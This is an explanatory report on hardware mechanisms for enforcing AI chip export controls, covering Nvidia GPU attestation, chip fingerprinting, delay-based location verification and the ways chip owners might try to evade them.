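# Location verification, firmware attestation and cluster authorisation for AI chips: what they can verify, and about whom

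## What are these mechanisms, and why would anyone want them?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors on which companies build and run large AI models. Once a chip leaves the country, export controls alone give the government no reliable way to know where it is or who holds it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip, or in the basic software that controls it, that help someone check or enforce a rule about the chip's use. Researchers have proposed them for several purposes, the most immediate of which is to follow chips after their sale by establishing which chip is which, roughly where each one is, and whether it may join thousands of others to train a large model.

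The existing export rules work mostly on paper, and *Digitizing Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the whole approach as "largely analog". An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer, and in the United States the Department of Commerce grants it. Whether a seller needs one depends largely on the item's five-character classification code, as explained in *Above EAR99*, guidance from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Advanced AI chips fall under two codes that set performance thresholds, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes looks into a buyer before granting a licence, and afterwards it carries out end-use checks and site visits.

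Exporters check the buyer's name against the Entity List, an official blacklist of organisations, but a dishonest buyer can get round this by using a new shell company. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), anyone can set one up in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

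CNAS's working paper argues that because nobody can tell who has a chip or what they do with it, the government applies its controls to every shipment above a certain performance level, which burdens many benign users. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous capability needs less hardware each year, so the controls must widen to keep up. Better knowledge of where chips are might permit narrower rules. Ansari identifies the same gap from an engineering perspective. Export controls rely on someone being able to check the end user after the sale and detect diversion (the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that the rules forbid), but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

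### Why chips, rather than software or data

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes these chips from gaming cards by how fast they exchange data with one another. Developers need that speed because they train large models on a cluster, many chips joined by fast links to work on one task, often for weeks or months. Shavit wrote of hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses. Each chip also carries firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. The maker normally signs the firmware by attaching a cryptographic mark, and a chip that checks the mark can reject altered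 code.

A chip is in one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it round the world. Ansari identifies three properties that make computing hardware attractive to regulate: it is detectable, since large training runs draw a lot of power at a physical site; excludable, since governments can restrict who buys it; and quantifiable, since the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a model may be able to do. O'Gara and colleagues add that the supply depends on very few companies. TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia designs most of them, ASML provides essential manufacturing equipment, and all three are in the United States or countries allied with it. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

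The count is still incomplete, and it reveals little about what the chips are used for. Shavit noted that by 2023 makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme required and some perhaps impossible for any government to locate. Beneficial and criminal models train on the same hardware, and any difference lies in the code and data. Once a developer has trained a model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer cards, which checks on data-centre chips do not cover.

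### Identity, location and company

Attestation lets an outsider check which chip they are dealing with and what firmware it runs. The chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware with a secret key, which is stored in a protected part of the chip called the root of trust. The outsider checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot forge one. Google already uses hardware of this sort to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a related system for mobile phones, in which each phone has a unique number and a network can refuse service to a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices.

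Delay-based location verification checks roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a short message from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. IAPS estimates that the method is precise to somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, which can be enough to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but IAPS estimates that a cheat can fake a GPS signal for about $200, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. Location verification depends on attestation, because the timed reply has to carry the chip's own signature to prevent another machine from replying in its place.

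Cluster authorisation restricts which chips can work together. The chips themselves enforce the rule, running together at full speed only in an approved group. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the chips come as a pod, with fast links inside it and only slow ones to the outside. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the others before exchanging data with them, and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator or another trusted body can change. With either version, a customer could still use the chips for ordinary work but would find it hard to combine them for the largest training runs. A related mechanism is the operating licence, often called "offline licensing" in the literature. This is a signed, limited permission without which a chip stops or slows down, regardless of which other chips it is connected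 to.

All this information has to be checked against a chip registry, which records who received each chip and where it should be. In IAPS's outline, each entry holds an identifier such as a serial number, the purchaser's name and the place or country of deployment. If a check confirms a chip's identity and its presence in Malaysia, an official still needs the registry to learn whether it belongs there and whether the rest of the same order has stopped reporting. Shavit wanted producing countries to track the supply of chips because an owner with unrecorded chips could offer only the declared ones for inspection and understate the total. In February 2024 a report led by three Cambridge institutes, with OpenAI and the GovAI research community, proposed tags on chips and a global registry of their locations, according to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states,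 report says* (2024).

### Reporting and enforcing

A reporting mechanism provides information about a chip, which keeps working even if the reports stop. An enforcing mechanism stops or limits the chip unless some condition is met. Attestation on its own only reports, whereas cluster authorisation and operating licences enforce. Location verification can do either. If response times cast doubt on an owner's claim about where the chips are, a regulator might send investigators. But IAPS describes "region locking", which disables a chip whose location can't be verified, much as printer makers restrict ink cartridges to one part of the world. A milder lock would slow the links between chips until the owner gave an explanation.

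Even a mechanism that only reports a chip's location can reveal a possible problem when the reports stop. IAPS counts a chip that has stopped reporting among the suspicious cases, and AI Frontiers says the benefit is that regulators can focus limited enforcement resources on such cases. But someone still has to investigate on site, perhaps in a country whose government doesn't want them to, and the chip keeps computing in the meantime.

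Enforcement removes the wait, but an owner whose chip is disabled has a strong reason to attack the mechanism, so the hardware must withstand more. Owners must also trust whoever controls the permissions, since a fault or a change of policy could stop a machine they have paid for. The Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door through which officials could reach private data, gives them some reason to worry. CNAS's working paper contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones, which blocks illegitimate firmware while protecting the customer's privacy. Reporting raises a similar problem. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that governments could use hardware monitoring for unreasonable surveillance of people who use their chips for legitimate purposes.

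### A short history

Shavit's early design, the one later authors cite most often, was meant to let governments verify rules on the training of large models and had little to do with smuggling. He took as his example the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which international inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In his scheme, firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the transcript led to the saved weights. The third part of the scheme was tracking the chip supply, to make sure that the sample was drawn from all chips, not just the declared ones.

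Export controls soon gave the idea a more pressing use. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of worrying models, and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had it from the controls. Three months later Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which introduced the term "on-chip governance" and named export enforcement as an especially promising near-term application. They outlined a hardened security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware and, where applicable, its operating licence were valid and up to date. They found that commercial chips already had much of the required function but lacked protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months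 and four years to provide that protection. They also wanted a way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where required.

Other work in 2024 considered the parts separately. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed the fixed set of chips. IAPS focused on location and distinguished finding a chip anywhere on earth, which leaves several problems unsolved, from showing only that it is not in a restricted country. IAPS concluded that the narrower check was probably worth adding as soon as possible, and that software alone might do it for less than $1,000,000 over several years. The proposal has since reached Congress in Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act.

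*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described a form of licensing that a chip maker could deliver by firmware update, within a year, to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. Its successor, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledged that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat the firmware version at a single point of failure, and proposed putting thousands of small security blocks throughout future chips, each checking for authorisation separately. By April 2026 Ansari had sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by function and readiness, and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature.

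### Whom the checks would face

Shavit designed his scheme against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party who may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if he can still appear compliant. Many chip owners are less adversarial than that. A cloud company under close supervision, for example, may intend to comply anyway and welcome a cheap way to prove it. The covert adversary is closer to an opportunist, such as a reseller who would pass chips on to a forbidden customer if nobody was looking but complies when checks make cheating risky. A committed evader never intends to comply. *Secure, Governable Chips* similarly distinguishes "minimally, covertly, and openly adversarial" contexts and recommends different defences for each.

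Adversaries differ in both their resources and their determination to cheat. Ansari classes them as commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states, which is largely a ranking by resources, but a determined evader could be a small smuggling ring or a government with excellent laboratories. IAPS considers both factors. It judges that satellite positioning and similar methods are probably secure enough for a company that depends on its good standing with regulators, but not for anyone with even a moderate incentive to cheat at the risk of being caught. Delay-based checks would probably dissuade most adversaries from trying to fake a location, and together with a registry they would probably make evasion at scale impractical for most non-state actors. These are IAPS's estimates and are not based on field trials.

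The central objection to all of these mechanisms is that they make only compliant owners visible. On this view, committed evaders will obtain chips that lack the functions, disable the functions, or never respond, so the mechanisms do nothing against the people who gave governments a reason to want them.

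## How can a chip prove its identity and its firmware?

Leading AI chips can already produce the signed statements that attestation requires. Nvidia built this ability into its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, which includes the H100, as part of a feature called confidential computing. It designed the feature for commercial customers, such as a bank that rents a GPU in someone else's data centre. The bank wants to hide its data from the people who run the machine, and before sending any, it wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware.

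Nvidia gives an overview of its system in a white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), at IBM Research and Ohio State University, give an independent account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Because most of the system is closed and Nvidia leaves many technical details undocumented, they had to intercept messages between Nvidia's software and an H100, extract the chip's reports and certificates, and compare the results with Nvidia's patents. Some details remained unclear. For example, according to a talk at Nvidia's developer conference, one of the chip's security processors handles attestation, but according to the patents, a different one does. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy harmless, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that a verifier has to trust anyway.

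### A fused key and signed firmware

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed document stating that the matching public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. The verifier (whoever wants to check the chip) sees the certificate and the public key but never the secret key. A counterfeit chip, or a program that imitates a GPU, fails this check because it has no key that Nvidia has certified.

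Proving a chip's identity doesn't show what firmware it is running, and a genuine H100 running altered firmware could send false reports. Secure boot guards against this. When the chip powers on, it first runs code stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. That code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid, and the same process continues through the chip's other processors. On some boards, a separate security controller made by Microchip also checks the earliest firmware. Once the firmware has loaded, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset. An owner therefore cannot get the chip to run his own firmware, or even a slightly altered version of Nvidia's.

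If Nvidia fixes a flaw in a new firmware release, the old release still carries a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. A chip with rollback protection also refuses releases its maker has withdrawn, for instance by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's design covers, and Nvidia had introduced firmware revocation, the ability to withdraw an approved release, before the Hopper generation. Attestation adds a second defence, because the chip reports which version it is running and the verifier can reject outdated versions.

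To make that report, the chip computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each component. Changing a single character of the firmware produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write different firmware with the same hash. An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

The hashes also help determine the key that signs the report. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU mixes its fused secret with certain firmware hashes to produce a second key, the attestation key. The fused key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. Changing the firmware covered by those hashes changes the attestation key, so someone who swaps that firmware can't keep using the old certificate, which doesn't match the new key.

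### One exchange with an H100

Gu and colleagues tested an H100 running version 96.00.61.00.01 of the firmware stored on the GPU board. One of their two set-ups used release 550.54.15 of the driver, the software through which the host computer controls the GPU. A check of this chip would go as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number for use in this exchange only, which the GPU must include in its report. An owner who saved a good report last month can't send it again, because it contains last month's number.

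2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. They link Nvidia's root certificate, at the top, to the key that will sign the report. Since the owner of the machine controls the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and substitutes its own copy. Without this precaution, a dishonest driver could supply a whole chain of the owner's invention.

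3. The verifier asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia could use revocation to withdraw trust from a chip whose key it knows to have leaked. This request has a nonce of its own, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company's list of what a completed check establishes, so nobody can replay an old answer from before the revocation.

4. The GPU sends its report, with the nonce, the 64 records and the version numbers of the driver and firmware, all signed with the attestation key. The driver carries the report but can't alter it, because any alteration would invalidate the signature.

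5. The verifier reads the two version numbers and downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for each. Nvidia publishes these by product and release, and a wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, shows some of the entries, among them one for driver 535.104.05 on GH100, the Hopper chip inside the H100.

6. The verifier compares each record in the report with the values that Nvidia allows. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into a state in which it accepts confidential work.

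A failed check does not always mean tampering. Nvidia has warned customers that some Hopper GPUs can fail attestation after an official repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the chip's physical measurements, which can cause the failure under a range of driver releases even though the GPU is still secure. A regulator who treated every failure as evasion would wrongly accuse some owners of repaired chips.

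Customers can run these checks themselves or leave them to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service, the service compares a GPU's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed result. Intel offers a combined check of processor and GPU, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A government using attestation as it stands would rely on Nvidia for the certificates and the reference values, and quite possibly for the result too. Through the service, Nvidia also collects each GPU's unique identity and the internet address from which the request came.

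### What changed with Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, changed little about how a single chip proves its identity. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical to Hopper's, with the same software, steps and form of result.

Blackwell's larger changes concern data in transit. Hopper has a mode in which eight GPUs work together for one customer, and Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains that attestation then covers both the GPUs and the switches between them. Traffic between those GPUs is unencrypted in this mode, but Blackwell encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's main memory, which the H100 leaves unprotected. Both generations can pass encrypted data between the GPU and the computer's central processor through a shared holding area. With a compatible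 processor, Blackwell can instead encrypt the connection itself, which is faster.

Gu and colleagues noticed one change that affects start-up. Nvidia's driver code suggests that on Blackwell, the security processor that handles attestation can also start the GPU's control processor. On Hopper, a different component started it. They interpret the change as Nvidia gathering its early security checks in one place.

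Blackwell's encrypted links hide the customer's data but do not strengthen the proof of the chip's identity. They give a bank with secrets on the GPU good reason to prefer Blackwell, but are much less useful to a regulator who only wants to know which chip is responding. The regulator also doesn't need the chip to run in confidential mode, because Nvidia offers attestation outside that mode too.

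### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that someone used an Nvidia-certified key after the verifier chose its random number. If the key has not been extracted from its chip, the reply also proves that the chip started with firmware matching a release known to Nvidia. That release may be an old one, because reference values exist for many versions, and a verifier who wants to exclude old versions has to set that rule separately.

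The current version of *GPU Claims* has 31 entries for each GPU. They cover the certificates, the nonce, the driver and firmware versions, the hardware model and a unique identifier. They also show whether secure boot is on and whether the chip's debugging functions, which engineers use to inspect its internal workings, are off. No entry gives the chip's owner, its country or the work it is doing.

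The certificate connects a key to a chip that Nvidia made but does not name the buyer. When a reseller passes the chip on, the key goes with it, and the new holder's replies are as valid as the old one's. A smuggled H100 can therefore pass attestation. Only a chip registry could show that its serial number belongs to a buyer in another country.

A signed reply also doesn't show where the chip is, because it looks the same wherever it was sent from. To check location, the verifier has to time the reply as well. Nvidia's location software takes roughly this approach. Before the software's release, TechInformed described it as an optional service built on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions.

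The report also leaves out the customer's software. A user of Nvidia's developer forum modified Nvidia's driver, loaded it, and was somewhat surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. The user asked about this in a thread titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The reply explained that attestation covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU but doesn't directly check the driver itself.

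Checking the software around the GPU requires a further signed statement from the central processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the verifier checks both statements together, and the processor's statement covers the software the machine loaded at launch. An outsider could learn from this that an approved program had started, but not what model the owner trained with it, or for whom. That is why Shavit's scheme needed its snapshots and training transcripts.

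### Why the key must stay inside the chip

A signature proves that the signer has the key. If somebody copies the fused key out of an H100, an ordinary computer can sign as the chip, and the verifier can't tell from the signature. The firmware check fails too, because whoever holds the fused key can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any list of hashes, including Nvidia's reference values. The real chip could then leave the country while a computer at the approved address kept responding to the verifier in its place.

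Every GPU has its own key, so extracting the key from one chip does not expose the others. An evader who wanted to move a thousand chips this way would need to extract a thousand keys. The cost and reliability of each extraction therefore matter a great deal, as does the risk of destroying the chip.

Nvidia designed the H100's confidential computing to protect a tenant from the operator of the machine, not to withstand sophisticated physical attacks by the chip's owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens in on the connections between components, but put more sophisticated ones out of scope. Gu and colleagues draw the same boundary and explain that opening a modern GPU package is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That may well deter a cloud operator who wants one customer's data. It may not deter a suspect in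 an export enforcement case, who owns the chips, has them for years, and may be willing to ruin a few while learning how to open the rest.

Researchers with physical access to hardware have broken related protections, but it is less certain how far such attacks threaten the fused key of an H100. The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues reported to Nvidia concern data passing between the central processor and the GPU, and do not affect the fused key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites laboratory studies of extraction and concludes that someone could "potentially" obtain the keys. A small reseller probably has little chance of doing so, but it would be unwise for a treaty to assume that the key is safe from a state with good laboratories.

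Nertney and Mandakolathur also leave denial of service out of scope, including cases where an operator cuts off the network or the power. Attestation can expose a false answer, but it can't force an owner to answer.

### Identifying a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose to identify each GPU by physical traits left by manufacturing. Two chips of the same model are never exactly alike, and the differences affect how fast their parts run. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used small variations in speed to tell identical GPUs apart through the limited access a web page has to a visitor's graphics hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies a similar idea to rented GPUs, combining a fingerprint of the chip with a test of its class and a rough limit on its location.

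Tee and Happel's method identifies a chip by the order in which its processing units reach a shared counter. The Nvidia GPU they tested, the H200, has many of these units working in parallel. Their program makes one thread (a single line of computation) in each unit compete to read the counter and increase it by one. The number a thread reads shows its place in the order, which differs from chip to chip. After many rounds, the program joins all the numbers into one long fingerprint.

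A cheat could record a fixed fingerprint once and keep sending it. To prevent this, the verifier gives the program a seed, a number that determines which threads compete and how long each one waits, so the same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed. The seed serves the same purpose as the nonce in ordinary attestation. Before the sale, a trusted party runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results. Later, a server sends the chip one of the unused seeds, compares the answer with the stored fingerprints and times the reply.

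To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between them, position by position:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

A small total suggests the same chip. The experiment used 24 H200s rented from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs formed the stored record and the other two were used as later checks. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right chip in 98.8 per cent of single checks. Taking the better match from two checks identified the right chip every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 per cent. In a separate test on eight GPUs, 16 different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

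These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. At the lower end of that interval, a check of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500 of them, and the true number could be higher because a larger population contains more chips with nearly identical fingerprints. The accuracy test was also easier than real enforcement because every chip in it had a stored record, and the program only had to choose the nearest. A verifier in the field has to decide whether a reply comes from the expected chip or from something it has never seen, so it needs a cut-off for rejecting poor matches. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict cut-off would reject some genuine chips.

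Tee and Happel say they still need to establish whether the fingerprint stays the same over a chip's lifetime, across temperatures, and after the chip is transported or switched off and on. This stability is essential for export controls, because the trusted party takes the fingerprint before the chip is sold and shipped abroad.

The number of stored fingerprints limits how often anyone can check a chip. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and each seed can be used only once. With eight stored runs per seed, as in the test, preparing enough seeds for one check a day over five years would take almost twelve hours on each chip before it left the factory.

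The run time also complicates location checks, because the verifier must subtract it from the total delay. An owner who makes the program run faster can therefore hide a longer signal journey. Cutting 1 per cent from a run time of 2.9 seconds saves 29 milliseconds, in which light could travel about 4,300 kilometres and back.

The scheme also fails if an owner can simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having it. Tee and Happel have not ruled this out, and they expect that ruling it out would take several rounds of attacks and fixes, with help from experts on the GPUs' internal design. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check. Even a fingerprint that nobody could imitate would identify only the hardware, so the verifier would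 still need the chip's signed report to learn what firmware it was running.

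## How can response times show where a chip is?

The time a chip takes to reply to a landmark server sets a maximum distance between the two, whatever location the chip's owner has declared. How tight that limit is depends on signal speed, the time the chip takes to prepare its answer, and the route the messages take.

### The distance bound

Suppose the server measures a time T between sending its message and receiving the reply. In that time the message travels to the chip, the chip spends a time P preparing its reply, and the reply travels back. The signal was therefore on its way for T − P. If the chip is at a distance d, the two journeys together covered at least 2d, because no cable is shorter than a straight line. With v as the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled:

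2d ≤ v × (T − P), and so d ≤ v × (T − P) / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Since the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 150 km in a vacuum or 100 km in fibre. The fibre figure gives a tighter limit, but it assumes that the signal went through fibre. Radio and satellite links carry signals at almost the vacuum speed, so a cautious verifier uses 150 km.

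Suppose a landmark server is in Singapore, and a chip's owner has declared that the chip is across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. The regulator worries that it is actually in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China and which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The chip replies to the server in 4 milliseconds. Even if the signal was travelling for all of that time, the chip is within 400 km by fibre, or 600 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and a little over 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip is not in Hong Kong.

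| Round trip, with nothing subtracted | Farthest possible by fibre | Farthest possible in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a radio or satellite link |
| 34 ms | 3,400 km | 5,100 km | Yes |

### The time a chip spends signing

The chip has to sign its reply to prove that the reply came from the right chip, and signing takes time. If signing takes 30 milliseconds, the chip in Johor replies after 34 milliseconds instead of 4. A server that can't tell how much of that time was spent signing has to treat all of it as travel time. The extra 30 milliseconds increase the fibre bound by 3,000 km, so even an honest owner's reply can no longer rule out Hong Kong.

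Subtracting a standard 30 milliseconds from every reply would create the same weakness as with the fingerprinting program. An owner who got the chip to sign in 5 milliseconds could reply from Hong Kong in 31, and the server would place the chip within 100 km of Singapore. A verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature, and may not know what that is.

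A better protocol, known as distance bounding, keeps the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the server first agree on a secret number. The server then sends a random number, and the chip combines it with the secret in a simple operation that takes almost no time and sends back the result. The server times only this step. The chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards, so a slow signature doesn't affect the measurement. The chip can't prepare its answer before the random number arrives, and a machine closer to the server can't answer in its place without the secret. If the simple operation takes 10 microseconds, counting that time as travel time loosens the vacuum bound by only 1.5 km.

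In a later outline of how to build such a system, IAPS uses a similar order, in which the chip and the landmark first identify themselves to each other over an encrypted connection and the landmark then sends its pings. Most AI chips can't carry out this exchange themselves, so the computer's central processor has to do it for them. Under the outline, that processor must do no more than pass on messages the AI chip has produced, because if it could copy the chip's credentials, a computer in Johor could answer for a GPU in another country. Keeping the credentials from the central processor is harder when both processors are in one package. All of this assumes that the chip's key is still inside the chip, which Tee and Happel wanted to avoid assuming when they proposed fingerprints.

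Existing AI chips can take part in these checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. This is good evidence that the chip's attestation functions are adequate for the task, though sorting thousands of chips correctly in dozens of countries would be far harder than a demonstration.

Nvidia has since built its own version. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. It was to appear first on Blackwell chips, while Nvidia looked for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects the network delay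 and readings such as temperature and power use, signs them with the certificate built into the chip, and sends them to Nvidia. The strength of this evidence depends on who measures the delay. If Nvidia's server times the reply, physics limits how far away the chip can be. If software on the customer's machine takes the measurement, the signature shows only that nobody changed the number after the chip signed it. IAPS therefore recommends that the server record the times.

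### Owners can add delay but can't remove it

The holder of a chip can delay its reply by keeping it back or by sending it on an indirect route, for example through a VPN, a service that passes traffic through another computer to hide where it came from. As AI Frontiers points out, a slower reply only widens the area in which the chip could be, so neither method can make a chip in Hong Kong look as if it were in Johor.

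So a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show where it is. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hong Kong, from a chip in Johor on a congested line, or from a chip in Johor whose owner deliberately delayed the reply. The check can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but in practice it can't show that a chip is inside one. A landmark in Hong Kong could in principle detect a smuggled chip by receiving a very quick reply from it, but any smuggler who expects the test will delay the reply.

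Congestion can only add delay, so it can make an honest chip look farther away than it is. To reduce these false alarms, each landmark in IAPS's outline takes about 20 measurements in a row and uses the fastest. An honest chip then needs only one quick reply to pass. The extra attempts don't make cheating easier, because a distant chip's signals can't travel faster than light.

Some false alarms will remain. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, attributes them to formulas that treat congestion as constant when it changes from moment to moment. It suggests measuring the network's delay separately from the time the cryptographic handshake takes. IAPS would compare results over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persisted. Before anyone opened an investigation, analysts could trace the traffic's path and ask the internet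 provider how its network is laid out.

### A region, not an address

One timed reply shows that the chip is somewhere inside a disc centred on the landmark. Replies to several landmarks give several discs, and the chip must be in the region where they overlap. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Find My, Apple's service for locating lost phones and headphones. The purpose is similar, but the comparison is misleading about the result, because Find My shows a point on a map and response times give only a region.

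This region will rarely be small enough to identify a building. To confine a chip to within 100 metres, a landmark would have to be very close to it and account for the round-trip time to within two-thirds of a microsecond. No ordinary internet connection is that steady. The 4-millisecond reply in the example is equally consistent with every data centre in Johor and Singapore. If the export licence names one data centre and the owner moves the chips to a competitor's building down the road, the pings will probably not reveal the move.

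IAPS noted in 2024 that if a chip has always replied to a given landmark in roughly the same time, a sudden change in either direction could mean that someone has moved it. The change could also mean that the data centre has switched internet providers, so a regulator could treat it only as a reason to investigate.

For export controls, knowing the chip's region is often enough. The regulator wants to know that the chip is not in China, and a single disc that doesn't touch China shows this. Locating a chip that could be anywhere on earth is harder, because the verifier has to estimate distances from delays, and the owner can distort those estimates by adding different delays for different landmarks.

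### Physical limits and statistical estimates

Internet traffic rarely travels near the physical speed limit, because cables follow coasts and roads and equipment along the way delays messages. The true distance is therefore usually much shorter than the bound allows, and IAPS would use this to narrow the region where a chip could be. Landmarks at known locations would ping one another, giving a delay and a distance for each pair. From many such measurements, analysts would draw a curve showing the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observations below it.

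The tighter region is less reliable. About one pair in 20 lies beyond the curve, so the calibrated estimate will sometimes be too small even without cheating. It can also mislead when an owner has a better connection than the landmarks had. IAPS's 2024 paper gives the example of dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that a customer can lease for private use. Signals on it avoid the usual congestion and detours, so a chip would look closer than it is. IAPS thinks this approach is expensive, requires specialist knowledge and could be detected by other checks, which sounds right for a reseller but less so for a government.

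A reply from Hong Kong cannot reach Singapore in 4 milliseconds, however good the cable. When the forbidden territory is far away, a regulator can rely on this physical limit and ignore the calibration. The statistical estimate matters only when the border is close, and an official should then treat a pass as evidence that the chip is probably outside the forbidden territory, not as proof.

### Landmarks and borders

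How close is too close? Let the landmark be a kilometres from the chip and b kilometres from the nearest forbidden territory. Suppose an honest reply takes k times as long as it would through a perfectly straight fibre. Using the cautious vacuum speed, the server will place the chip within 1.5 × k × a kilometres, so the check succeeds only if

1.5 × k × a < b

With a landmark 50 km away and traffic that takes twice the ideal time, the disc has a radius of 150 km. That is precise enough around Singapore, but not in Seoul, which is roughly 50 km from North Korea. To rule out North Korea, a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within a third of a millisecond. At the same rate of delay, only chips within about 17 km of the landmark could reply that quickly. An unexplained delay of a tenth of a millisecond in the chip or its host computer would add 15 km to the radius.

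IAPS wants landmark servers placed more densely near the borders of restricted countries, especially between Taiwan and China and between North and South Korea. Elsewhere, it would put them where large numbers of AI chips are legally sold. Operators could rent most of the servers from cloud companies instead of building them.

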